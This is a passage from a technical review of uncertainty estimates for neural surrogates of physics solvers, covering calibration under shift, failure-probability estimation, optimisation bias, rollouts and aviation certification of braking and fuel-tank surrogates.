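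The growth ratios were 0.70 for the Gaussian process and 0.77 for dropout. If every point in the airfoil's flow field had followed the average, a ratio of 0.70 would have raised the z-RMS only to about 1.4. Much of the increase to 4.66 must therefore come from points where the error grew a lot but the stated uncertainty stayed small. Because the growth ratio compares averages, it can understate these local failures.

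The same Gaussian process's epistemic uncertainty separated the unfamiliar angles from the familiar ones well, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for dropout. An engineer could have used this uncertainty to decide which cases to send to the solver, but not to judge how large the surrogate's errors were on them.

### Why one scale factor cannot repair a growth ratio

Rescaling multiplies every standard deviation by the same number s, before and after the shift:

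(s × σ after) / (s × σ before) = σ after / σ before

Rescaling multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels in the growth ratio and leaves it unchanged. For example, if rescaling made the ensemble's pressure uncertainty for cars exactly right on Fastbacks, with the typical error and standard deviation both 10 in some unit, the error on Estatebacks would be 13.5 and the standard deviation 11.1. Multiplying the standard deviations by a further 1.22 would correct the Estatebacks but make the Fastback intervals 22% too wide.

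The right factor depends on the shift. For the ensemble's pressure predictions, it would be about 1.03 on Notchbacks and 1.22 on Estatebacks. For the Gaussian process on the unfamiliar airfoil angles, it would have to be 4.66 to bring the z-RMS back to 1. A developer could use a separate factor for each kind of input, but calculating each one requires solver runs from the new regime, and an engineer who has those runs can recalibrate directly.

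### Two crash runs with normal-looking intervals

In the crash study, Tangsali and colleagues measured errors at 185 points around the driver's and passenger's areas. They report no growth ratio for this study because all seven held-out designs lay within the sampled ranges of sheet thickness. The Gaussian-process surrogate still had the failure described earlier. Its error was about 3.5 times as large on two of the seven runs, but its intervals were no wider. The car's rebound dominated the response in both runs. Dropout's error was 1.77 times as large on these two runs, while its calibrated uncertainty was 17% lower.

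The Gaussian process's stated uncertainty was about equal in all seven runs, and its pooled z-RMS was 0.99. Its errors must therefore have been roughly half the stated standard deviation in the five easy runs and 1.7 times that deviation in the two difficult ones.

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. The Gaussian process was also a poor predictor here, with a typical error of 59.5 mm against 30.5 mm for dropout, so a better-fitting one might behave differently.

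### From a pressure field to drag

An engineer who wants the uncertainty of a drag coefficient has to derive it from uncertainties at many thousands of surface points. The coefficient itself is a weighted sum over the cells of the surface mesh:

C_D = κ Σ A_i [(n_i · d) p_i − τ_i · d]

A_i is the area of cell i, n_i the direction it faces, d the direction of drag, p_i the pressure and τ_i the wall shear stress. The constant κ converts a force into a coefficient. For the pressure part alone, write w_i = κ A_i (n_i · d). The variance is then:

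variance = Σ w_i² σ_i² + 2 Σ w_i w_j cov(p_i, p_j), with the second sum over all pairs of cells

A surrogate that outputs only a standard deviation at each point provides the first sum but not the second. The second sum has far more terms and depends on how the errors at different points vary together. Leaving it out means assuming that those errors are independent.

Even a weak correlation between errors can make an average much more uncertain. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally weighted points, the standard deviation of the average was 0.01σ with independent errors. It rises to 0.20σ if every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.04. Adding up all the standard deviations, as if every error had the same sign, would overstate the uncertainty. The weights on a real car also have both signs, because pressure on the front pushes the car back and pressure on the rear pushes it forward,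 so some correlated errors cancel.

An ensemble can estimate drag uncertainty without the missing covariances. Each of the five members predicts a whole field, so one can compute a drag coefficient from each field and take the standard deviation of the results. The fields already include any correlation between points. When Tangsali and colleagues did this on their 300 test cars, the ensemble's average drag uncertainty was 15 to 22 times the figure calculated by assuming that points were independent, depending on body style.

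For dropout, the same change made a difference of only about 10%, so the dropout fields must have varied almost independently from point to point, or their correlated variations must have cancelled in the drag. Whole-field propagation is therefore only as good as its input fields. The Gaussian-process layer could not be included because this version provides a variance at each point but no joint distribution over the field.

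The larger uncertainty did not help identify the cars with the largest drag errors, because no method's stated drag uncertainty tracked the actual error consistently enough. One reason the team gives is a bias shared by all the predictions, which fits the accuracy figures. Compared with using the first member alone, averaging all five reduced the pressure error on Fastbacks from 0.231 to 0.208 but raised the drag error from 4.4% to 5.7%. On Estatebacks, the drag error stayed near 10%. If the members' drag errors had been independent, averaging should have reduced them considerably.

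### Do the two studies disagree about ensembles?

Part of the disagreement arises because the scores measure different things. Mouli and colleagues mainly tested whether the uncertainty was larger where the errors were larger, after rescaling it to fit the errors outside the training range. The growth ratio measures whether the uncertainty rose enough without rescaling. An ensemble can pass the first test and fail the second, and the rise in calibration error on the heat equation suggests that this ensemble would have done somewhat poorly on the second.

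Tangsali and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between error and uncertainty within each car, which, like n-MeRCI, ignores scale. The ensemble had no advantage on this measure for Estatebacks. Its correlation was 0.56, the same as dropout's, while the Gaussian process's was 0.71.

The most plausible reason is that the heat-equation networks fitted their training problem better. The ensemble members made almost no error on familiar cases, so most of their error outside the training range came from behaviour that the data had not constrained, and the members disagreed about that behaviour. The car networks had a relative pressure error of about 20% even on familiar cars. Their members shared much of this error, so disagreement between them could not show where it was. The heat-equation study also used ten members rather than five and varied a single number rather than a shape, but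 neither study isolates these effects.

Other work supports the view that the result depends on the problem and the network. Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers*, used ensembles of only two members on several equations. On test inputs from the same distribution as the training data, the correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from 0.41 to 0.94 depending on the equation. In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026), ensembles of fully connected networks caught more than 80% of the large errors while flagging fewer than 20% of predictions, but ensembles of networks that evolve a compressed state over time had to flag many more predictions to catch as many errors.

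The other two methods are just as sensitive to how developers build them. Song and colleagues tested surrogates on 100 unseen car shapes and found that ordinary dropout covered 78% of the true values. Their version, which randomises only the first stage of the network, covered 95% with narrower bands. They warn that the scale fitted on held-out cases may not hold under a severe shift. In *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026) fit a Gaussian process to the errors of an already trained network, using features from several of its layers. They report calibration competitive with ensembles and robustness to changes in geometry, so other Gaussian process designs may not perform as poorly as NVIDIA's did on Estatebacks.

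### Later tests on fusion plasmas and atoms

In *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, Vakhshouri (2026) tested five-member ensembles that predict how fast an instability grows at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor. One test trained the ensembles on plasmas with a less triangular cross-section and evaluated them on 11,664 more triangular ones. The average error rose by about 28% on these shifted cases, and conformal intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered 85.3%.

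The ensemble's spread was poor at distinguishing the new shapes, with an AUROC of 0.63. It was much better at identifying cases where the interval missed the solver's value, with an AUROC of 0.86. Identifying misses is more useful, but a strict alarm threshold lost most of that benefit. The alarm flagged only 2% of the shifted cases, and 92% of the flagged cases were misses.

On data from real machines, the ensemble's spread sometimes detected unusual inputs that simpler checks could not. For a plasma from the American tokamak DIII-D, the five ensemble members disagreed strongly even though all the summary inputs were inside their training ranges. The pressure profile was more peaked than is typical in the training data.

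A second surrogate in the same work flagged all three tokamaks missing from its training data. For one of them, the European machine JET, it predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the solver gave 1.81. The spread was about six times larger than usual, but the error was about 60 times larger. In this single case, the surrogate was right to flag the machine, but its spread was nearly useless as an error bar.

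Vakhshouri also reports a mistake that other developers could easily repeat. An early version of the work found a rank correlation of 0.69 between spread and error, but one of the five ensemble members had not finished training. Once it had, the correlation on familiar cases fell to about zero. Members can disagree because one of them is bad, so disagreement alone doesn't show that an ensemble is good.

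On the test set of another fusion surrogate, spread followed error closely. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) reports an average error of 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest.

Much further from the training data, uncertainty can stop rising with error. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms on crystals compressed far beyond anything in the training data. The ensembles' uncertainty rose at first, though more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A detector with a threshold on that uncertainty could flag a moderately unfamiliar crystal and accept a far more extreme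 one.

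## Rare failures, design optimisation and repeated time steps

The tests described so far count every case equally and use inputs chosen without looking at the surrogate's predictions. A surrogate that does well in these tests can still give misleading results in engineering uses that break these conditions. A small failure probability depends on a tiny fraction of cases, an optimiser picks designs based on the surrogate's predictions, and a surrogate that steps through time produces its own next input.

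### Small failure probabilities

Engineers often need the probability that a structure fails when its loads and materials vary at random. They define a limit-state function g, such as strength minus load, which is negative when the structure fails. For random inputs Z, the failure probability is:

P_f = P(g(Z) < 0)

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which involves running the solver on many random inputs and counting the failures. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, give the rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least ten failures. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that means about 100,000 solver runs. A surrogate could process that many inputs in seconds.

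A small surrogate error near the failure limit has a large effect on the estimated failure probability. Suppose a stress, rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution, causes failure above 3.72. The true failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. A surrogate that always predicts 0.1 too low predicts failure only when the true stress exceeds 3.82, so its estimate is 0.67 in 10,000, a third less. For a limit of 1.28, which the stress exceeds 10% of the time, the same surrogate would give an estimate of 8.4%, about a sixth less. The error would be hard to notice in an ordinary accuracy test, because the surrogate would still have an R² of 0.99.

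Training data are also scarce for failures, where they matter most. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random training runs has only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in this region. In the heat-conduction study by Wade and Teferra, a network trained on solver results had a slightly lower average error than one trained on the heat equation (1.70% against 1.89%), but its worst error was about twice as large (60 K against 29 K). They also retrained the equation-trained network with more weight on the cases it fitted worst, which were mostly the hottest. With 200 training cases, this cut the worst training error from 16 to 7 K but raised the worst test error from 77 to 97 K. Doubling the number of training cases without reweighting reduced the worst test error to 29 K.

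### Li and Xiu's counterexample and remedy

Li and Xiu showed that sampling a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is". In their simplest example, failure occurs when g is negative, but g is zero for every input, so the true failure probability is zero. A surrogate that always returns −1/N gives a failure probability of 100%, even though its error of 1/N can be made as small as one likes by increasing N.

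The example is extreme because every case lies exactly on the failure limit. When the response varies smoothly across the limit, as in the stress example, the estimate converges to the right answer as the surrogate's largest error shrinks. But it can still be far off at errors most engineers would accept. If the error never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.47 failures in 10,000.

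The remedy is to use the solver for the close calls. The engineer picks a margin γ and treats each random input according to the surrogate's prediction ĝ:

- if ĝ is below −γ, count a failure
- if ĝ is above γ, count the case as safe
- otherwise, run the solver and use its answer

The surrogate can then misclassify a case only if its error exceeds γ. If the engineer in the stress example knew that the error never exceeded 0.1, a margin of 0.1 would be enough. Roughly 100 of a million random inputs would need a solver run, and the estimate would equal the one from running the solver on all of them.

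Developers usually know a surrogate's average error, not its maximum. For this situation, Li and Xiu prove that the failure probability is accurate to within ε if:

γ > (root-mean-square error of ĝ) / √ε

The formula must allow for the largest errors falling in the few cases that matter, so the margin it gives can be very wide. To get the stress example right to within 1 in 100,000, a surrogate with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 would need a margin of 3.2, and the solver would have to run on about 29% of the inputs. With an error of 0.001, the margin would be 0.32 and the solver would have to run on only about 0.03% of the inputs.

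Li and Xiu also propose an iterative version that needs no margin. It reruns the cases closest to the predicted limit through the solver in batches of 100 and stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. They tested it on an equation for exponential decay with a failure probability of about 0.0036. With an accurate polynomial surrogate, 300 solver runs gave the same result as a million. But the method can stop too early, because a later batch may still change the estimate. With a cruder polynomial, it stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the true value.

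In *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) point out that the iterative version can also take nearly as much computation as plain Monte Carlo sampling. They instead fit extra polynomial surrogates close to the limit, so that fewer cases there need the solver.

### Neural surrogates near the failure limit

*A hierarchical neural hybrid method for failure probability estimation* (2019) introduced neural networks to this scheme. Li, Feng and Wang (2023) replaced the plain network with a neural operator in *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* and reported better results with a similar number of parameters.

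More recent work uses the failure limit to choose training runs. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, note that standard networks provide no reliable uncertainty estimate to guide this choice. Their method instead favours inputs for which the surrogate predicts a result close to the limit and whose internal features in the network differ from those of existing training runs. On problems with up to 100 random inputs, it was about as accurate as a method that used the solver throughout, with far fewer solver runs. However, because the surrogate's own predictions guide the search, the method could miss a separate failure region that those predictions do not indicate.

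In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) measured how much these choices matter for a slope whose soil strength varies from place to place. The quantity of interest is the factor of safety, the number by which the soil's strength can be divided before the slope fails. A value below 1 means the slope fails. Their reference solutions agreed with a commercial solver to within 2–3% and came from a network trained to satisfy the governing equations.

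Only one of 1,000 random slopes failed, so another 300 were drawn using importance sampling, which here meant sampling from a distribution centred near the failure limit and reweighting the results to correct for the shift. Of these 300, 128 failed. Surrogates were then fitted to the solutions.

| Estimate | Failures per 10,000 | Stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random slopes | 10 | 1.8–56 |
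| 300 slopes near the limit, reweighted | 9.1 | 6.5–12 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to random slopes only | 16 | none |
| Linear surrogate fitted to both sets | 6.7 | none |
| Neural operator fitted to both sets | 7.0 | 6.8–7.3 |
| Bishop's method, a simpler traditional calculation | 1.1 | 0.73–1.5 |

The linear surrogate without data near the limit gave 1.7 times the importance-sampling estimate. The neural operator has by far the narrowest interval, but it covers only the sampling error from evaluating four million slopes. Robjanghvad and Youwai calculate that a systematic error of 2% in the factor of safety, about the size of the operator's typical error, would roughly double or halve the failure probability. The interval is therefore about ten times too narrow. For a weaker slope that fails about 11% of the time, the same 2% error would change the probability by only 30–40%.

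Small errors in the physics also lead to large errors in failure probability. Bishop's method gives a factor of safety only 3–4% higher than the finite-element calculations, but its failure probability is 8.3 times lower. A finer mesh would lower the factor of safety by 2–4% and raise the failure probability two- to threefold, so even a surrogate that matched the solver perfectly could still give a very inaccurate failure probability.

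### Why optimisation finds the surrogate's errors

An engineer searching for a low-drag shape picks the design with the lowest predicted drag. This favours designs with low drag, but also designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

Suppose 100 designs all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the surrogate reports this standard deviation correctly. On average, the lowest of the 100 predictions is 0.2925. The 95% intervals contain the true value for about 95 of the 100 designs, but the interval for the selected design, the one with the lowest prediction, contains it only 8% of the time.

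The effect is smaller when the designs' true coefficients differ. If these vary with a standard deviation of 0.006, the selected design's predicted coefficient is about 0.017 below the average, and about 80% of that gain is real. Selection is therefore most misleading towards the end of an optimisation, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal. Neighbouring designs tend to have similar errors, which gives the search fewer independent chances to find one that looks better than it is. But a search can also reach unfamiliar shapes, where the errors are larger.

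The SUV search by Fan and colleagues, described earlier, is a published engineering example in which the surrogate underestimated the drag of the chosen design. Selection would produce an error in this direction, but one design can't show whether selection or an unfamiliar shape caused it. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) describes a vehicle surrogate with a moderate average error but a long tail of bad cases, the worst of which was a relatively tall vehicle with strong pressure variations over the hood. The paper warns that such failures could compromise design optimisation, and that the equation residual is not readily available as a check because the surrogate predicts only a quantity on the surface.

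Engineers also use optimisation to bound a response. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach of finding the surrogate's minimum and maximum over the allowed range of inputs. For a peak temperature, selecting the highest prediction favours overestimates and makes the upper bound too high, which is the safe direction. But a network that underestimates peaks, like the one in the heat-conduction study, can still make the bound too low.

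### Feedback covariate shift

Selection also breaks exchangeability, which conformal intervals require. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the situation feedback covariate shift. It arises in three steps:

1. Developers draw the training cases independently from one distribution and train a model on them.
2. The trained model determines which new designs are likely.
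3. Someone picks a design from this new distribution, and nature or a solver supplies the outcome by the same rules as before.

In an ordinary shift, such as a carmaker's move from saloons to pickups, the new cases come from a different distribution but do not depend on the training data. In design optimisation they do depend on it, because the trained model helps choose them. If one training run had been different, the model would have been slightly different and might have proposed another design. The errors on the training cases and on the new design are therefore no longer exchangeable.

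Fannjiang and colleagues restore the coverage guarantee with weights:

w(x; D) = density of x among designs proposed by a model trained on D / density of x in the training distribution

For each training case, D is the training set with that case removed and the new design added, along with a guess at the new design's outcome. This generally means retraining the model for every case and every guess, although some simple models need only one fit per case. With plenty of data, developers can instead set aside runs for calibration. Once the trained model is fixed, those runs and the new design are independent, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies.

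The team tested both versions on proteins rather than engineering designs. It sampled new proteins with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted quality), so a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. In the test with separate calibration data, a neural network predicted how well virus proteins package genetic material. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every λ, but at the strongest setting more than 17% of the designs received infinite intervals. In a smaller test on fluorescent proteins, many intervals at the strongest settings spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. In these tests, the simpler method, with weights that ignored the feedback, often gave intervals that were wider than necessary.

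An engineer can't always apply this method. The weights require a known probability density for the new designs, but a standard optimiser returns only a single best design. The guarantee also covers only a design drawn at random from the new distribution. If an engineer draws 100 designs and keeps the one with the best prediction, that choice reintroduces selection bias and the guarantee doesn't cover the chosen design.

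### Rechecking, retraining and penalising uncertainty

Running the solver on the winning design removes the surrogate's error from the final drag figure, much as SmOOD's fallback does for flagged designs. But it doesn't recover a better design that the search discarded because the surrogate overestimated its drag.

Retraining the surrogate on solver runs near the best design partly addresses this problem, and it led Fan and colleagues to a better SUV design. Each round requires more solver runs, and the next search may choose a design from another region where the surrogate is wrong, so the engineer has to check the new design as well.

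A third approach is to penalise uncertainty, for example by minimising the predicted drag plus twice its standard deviation. Suppose design A has a predicted drag coefficient of 0.290 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and design B has 0.294 with 0.002. Their scores are 0.302 and 0.298, so the search selects B. If the predicted standard deviation for A were only 0.0015, its score would be 0.293 and the search would select A. The penalty therefore works only if the predicted uncertainty rises where the errors do, and in the tests on cars and airfoils it often rose too slowly. Fannjiang and colleagues note that researchers have successfully designed enzymes using the uncertainty of Gaussian processes, but that it is unclear how to obtain practically meaningful guarantees for that uncertainty.

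Intervals can also show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the lower end of the interval less often exceeded the brightness of mKate2, one of the two parent proteins of the team's variants. A cautious designer would therefore have stopped at λ = 2.

Some optimisations limit the failure probability, which combines both problems. A search can then settle on a design because the surrogate understates its risk. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021) uses Li and Xiu's solver recheck when optimising the layout of material in a structure. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020) explains that engineers use surrogates for such problems because even an efficient rare-event method needs thousands of runs of the original model,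 which are generally impractical to repeat for each candidate design.

### Repeated time steps

Many surrogates for changing systems predict only one time step ahead. To simulate a longer period, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. Every input after the first therefore contains the surrogate's earlier errors. After enough steps, the inputs may be states that no solver run would produce.

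A simple model shows how the error can grow. Let e_t be the error after t steps, a the factor by which one step amplifies or damps an existing error, and b the new error that the surrogate adds at each step:

e_(t+1) = a × e_t + b

If b is 0.1 degrees and a is 0.9, the error levels off at 1 degree. If a is 1, it reaches 10 degrees after 100 steps, and if a is 1.05, it reaches about 260 degrees. A single-step test would show an error of 0.1 degrees in all three cases. These figures may also be too low, because b would probably increase as the states became less like the training data.

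The stated uncertainty can grow more slowly than the actual error for a similar reason. Suppose a is 1 and the surrogate correctly states a typical error of 0.1 degrees per step. Treating the errors of 100 steps as independent gives a total standard deviation of 1 degree. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 10 degrees. An ensemble avoids the assumption of independence if each member runs its own rollout. But if every member underpredicts the temperature by a further 0.1 degrees at each step, the spread between their predictions will be small even though all of them are 10 degrees too low.

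Chin's chain of three surrogates, described earlier, has a similar weakness because each later surrogate takes another's predictions as input. Real prediction errors reduced coverage in that chain far more than artificial disturbances of the same size, so adding random noise to a surrogate's inputs may be too easy a test for a rollout. The conformal method for time-dependent equations offers a guarantee only when the equation is linear.

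Developers can reduce rollout errors by choosing better training runs. Musekamp and colleagues ran ensembles through whole rollouts, averaged the members' disagreement over all time steps and grid points, and used this average to choose which starting conditions to send to the solver. Taking only the cases with the most disagreement can produce near-duplicates, so one of their best methods drew cases at random, giving those with more disagreement a higher probability. Across the methods and equations they tested, active selection cut the average error by up to 71% compared with random selection and also reduced the worst errors. The candidate and test runs came from the same distribution, so the gains apply to familiar starting conditions. Their main error measure also averages over the whole rollout, so a surrogate that is accurate early on and poor at the end can get the same score as one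 that is mediocre throughout.

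## Aircraft: landing distance, fuel-tank safety and certification

Aviation companies use surrogates onboard aircraft and on the ground, and different rules apply to each use. An onboard surrogate replaces a program that is too slow or too large for the flight computer. It is part of the aircraft, so it needs approval like any other airborne system. A ground surrogate helps engineers choose a design, as in the SmOOD study, or produce the analysis they submit for certification. The company then has to satisfy the rule for whatever it is calculating, such as the US regulation on fuel-tank flammability. It may also have to qualify the surrogate as a tool by showing that engineers can rely on its output.

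### A one-sided margin for landing distance

A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun must estimate how far the aircraft will travel before it stops. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) replaces the reference braking model with a small network that could run on board. If the surrogate predicts 1,500 metres and the aircraft needs 1,600, the crew may land on a runway that is too short, whereas a prediction of 1,700 metres may only lead them to divert unnecessarily.

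The team therefore defined safety as overestimation. For an input X drawn from a fixed distribution, a surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if:

P(surrogate's distance ≥ reference distance) ≥ 1 − ε

Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a later talk on the work at Airbus, gives the procedure and the numbers:

1. Train the network on 544,000 runs of the reference model.
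2. Compare its predictions with another 181,000 runs, the calibration set, and find the largest underestimate.
3. Add that amount to every prediction, so that the surrogate no longer underestimates any calibration run.
4. Bound the probability that it underestimates a new one.

The bound has this form:

P(underestimate) ≤ observed share of underestimates + remainder

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set. Its remainder term comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. In bounds of this type, the remainder shrinks as 1/√n when errors are common, but as 1/n when the sample of n runs contains no errors. The sample contains no errors after the shift, so 181,000 runs can support a very small ε.

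The simplest version of the bound requires the developers to choose the shift before they see the calibration data. If they chose the shift that removes all errors from a dataset and then used the same dataset to estimate the error rate, the estimate would be biased low. The team therefore proved a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

Before the shift, a network trained on squared error underestimated the distance in 55% of test cases, and an asymmetric loss reduced this only to 53%. After the shift, the estimated rate of underestimation on 181,000 separate test runs was at most 1 in 100,000, and the guaranteed rate was at most 4 in 10,000, with δ set to one in a billion.

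The shift made the predictions much less accurate, because the single worst underestimate in the calibration set determines the margin for every landing. For both networks, the mean squared error rose from between 5 and 6 to at least 112, so the typical error more than quadrupled. A third network, trained with an estimate of the eventual shift in its loss, had a mean squared error of 94 after shifting, still far above the unshifted figures.

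This procedure is closely related to split conformal prediction, with a one-sided interval and the largest calibration error as q. The ranking argument from conformal prediction would limit the probability of underestimation to 1 in 181,001, averaged over calibration sets. The guaranteed figure is about 70 times larger, mainly because it has to hold for almost every calibration set.

### Landings unlike the calibration runs

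The bound holds for any form of network or reference model, provided the calibration inputs and the future input are independent draws from the same distribution. It assumes the reference model is correct, and it doesn't limit how large an underestimate can be.

Ducoffe lists the choice of distribution as a limitation. Developers can use real landings or sample evenly from a declared range of conditions. Authorities require that range to be wider than the conditions met in actual operations, and one surrogate may have to serve several kinds of operation. Like conformal coverage, the guaranteed rate of 4 in 10,000 is only an average over the inputs.

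Suppose wet, downhill runways make up 1 in 1,000 of the calibration inputs. All the underestimates that the bound allows could fall on those runways, and the surrogate could then underestimate the distance for 40% of landings there. The guarantee is nearly worthless for an airline that flies mostly to such runways. The bound provides no protection in conditions that never occur in the calibration distribution.

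### Proofs that cover every input in a range

Formal verification avoids this problem within a declared range, because it proves a property for every input in the range, however often each one occurs. Ducoffe describes three ways to apply it to braking distance.

The first, developed with Gauffriau and Malgouyres, uses the fact that braking distance increases with speed. Take all speeds v between 60 and 61 metres per second. The reference distance there is never more than its value at 61. If the network already predicts at least that much at 60, and its design prevents its output from falling as speed rises, then:

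network(v) ≥ network(60) ≥ reference(61) ≥ reference(v)

The network therefore overestimates throughout the interval. With several inputs, the same argument applies to boxes, using the lowest and highest corners of each. The guarantee makes the network much less accurate. Its root-mean-square error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network and 302.6 for a network trained with 300 added to every distance.

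The second approach, linear relaxation, checks an existing network. It encloses each curved function inside the network between two straight lines and carries these limits through to the output, which gives a guaranteed minimum prediction for a whole box of inputs. If that minimum is above the highest reference distance in the box, the network is safe there. If it isn't, the limits may be too loose, so the program splits the box and tries again, without running the reference model again. The network doesn't have to be monotonic, so its output can both rise and fall as an input increases. When Ducoffe and colleagues applied this method to the braking network, they found the network highly conservative and suggested that formal bounds could help reduce the margin.

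The third approach, which is exact, represents the on or off state of each ReLU unit as a binary variable and gives the resulting optimisation problem to a standard solver. The team used it to check whether the braking network's output moves in the right direction when an input changes, which took less than ten hours on a laptop. But the method works only for piecewise-linear networks, which excludes those that use softsign, a smooth activation function common in flight software.

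Relaxation is much faster than exact methods but can't settle every case. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, it proved 74% of 304,000 input boxes safe in 15 minutes, while a complete check took 198 hours.

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) applies the same tools to another Airbus surrogate, a research prototype for maintenance planning that converts 216 loads on an aircraft into 81 stresses. The paper tests local stability, meaning that no change of up to 5% in the inputs pushes a predicted stress outside an allowed band. The procedure first searches for counterexamples with an adversarial attack, which changes the inputs in the direction that most affects the output. It then tries to prove the remaining cases stable by relaxation, and sends any that are still undecided to the exact solver.

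About 45% of the 1,000 test points were unstable, and the attack alone found all of them. The test is strict, since just one of the 81 stresses can make a point fail. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a surrogate that always predicted the same stresses would be useless but would still pass at every point.

### Fuel-tank flammability

Fuel vapour can explode if a tank is warm enough and contains enough oxygen. Many airliners therefore pump nitrogen-enriched air into their tanks. To certify such a system under US regulation 14 CFR 25.981(b), a manufacturer simulates more than 10,000 randomly generated flights and calculates what fraction of the time the vapour in the fleet's tanks is flammable.

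*Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing, describes a surrogate for these simulations. The researchers used three quarters of their 12,000 simulated flights for training and the rest for testing. Each flight had 15 inputs and 19 outputs that varied over time: ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels in the tanks. One network predicted the temperatures, and another predicted the oxygen levels, with the nine initial levels as extra inputs. An earlier surrogate from the same group predicted 109 outputs and was more than 10,000 times faster than the simulation.

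The team compared three sources of uncertainty estimates:

- **Deep ensembles** of 3 to 51 networks gave the most reliable intervals but were sometimes overconfident. The prediction error stopped improving after a few members, while coverage kept improving until there were about 23.
- **Quantile regression**, in which separate networks predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, took less computation but gave wider intervals.
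- **Monte Carlo dropout** with 100 passes had inconsistent coverage.

An engineer who chose the ensemble's size by accuracy alone would stop adding members far too early. An ensemble of five, as used in the car study, would probably have been too small here.

For the OOD test, the team trained the ensemble without maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels. The ensemble's median standard deviation on a flight was strongly associated with whether it was a maintenance flight. This is encouraging, but the team reports no AUROC, threshold or false-alarm rate, and a simple range check on the initial oxygen levels might have caught the same flights.

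A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above the limit. The table shows how well three versions of the surrogate identified those minutes. "General" is the earlier surrogate, and "focused" is a single version of the new one. The last column is the share of flammable minutes caught divided by the share of flags that were correct.

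| Surrogate | Flammable minutes caught | Flags that were correct | Accuracy | Predicted total, relative to the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 93.70% | 93.97% | 99.918% | 0.3% too low |
| Focused | 98.44% | 95.88% | 99.961% | 2.7% too high |
| Focused ensemble | 98.56% | 97.53% | 99.973% | 1.1% too high |

The accuracy figures imply that only about 0.7% of minutes were flammable. A surrogate that never predicted a flammable minute would therefore be 99.3% accurate, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a surrogate can identify flammable minutes.

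The last column matters most for certification, because the rule concerns total exposure across the fleet. The general surrogate was the most accurate on that measure, even though it missed about four times as many flammable minutes as the other two, because its false alarms almost cancelled its misses. Accuracy that depends on errors cancelling is fragile, and the small remaining error was an underestimate of exposure, which is the dangerous direction.

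Heidari and colleagues mention that the surrogate can be made more cautious simply by widening the dangerous temperature range and lowering the oxygen limit. This resembles the upward shift for landing distance, but they don't derive a bound on the remaining risk or report an interval for the fleet's total exposure.

The test flights came from the same set of simulations as the training flights. This is closer to actual use here than in most engineering applications, because the analyst decides how to generate the flights for a certification analysis. The test does not cover changes to the tank or the nitrogen system, after which the same flight could lead to different temperatures and oxygen levels.

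### What the authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance on machine learning, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working through individual applications. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The table summarises their account, but its monitoring questions come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

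| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Declare the conditions of use and show that the data represent them without critical gaps | Cover the valid range of inputs with data and treat behaviour outside it as unintended |
| Generalisation | Test on independent data and give quantified bounds on performance for new inputs | State the expected error, a statistical level of confidence in the output, and its sensitivity to small input changes |
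| Monitoring | Record data in service and explain how the operator will detect drift and declining performance | Limit initial approvals to models that do not change after deployment |

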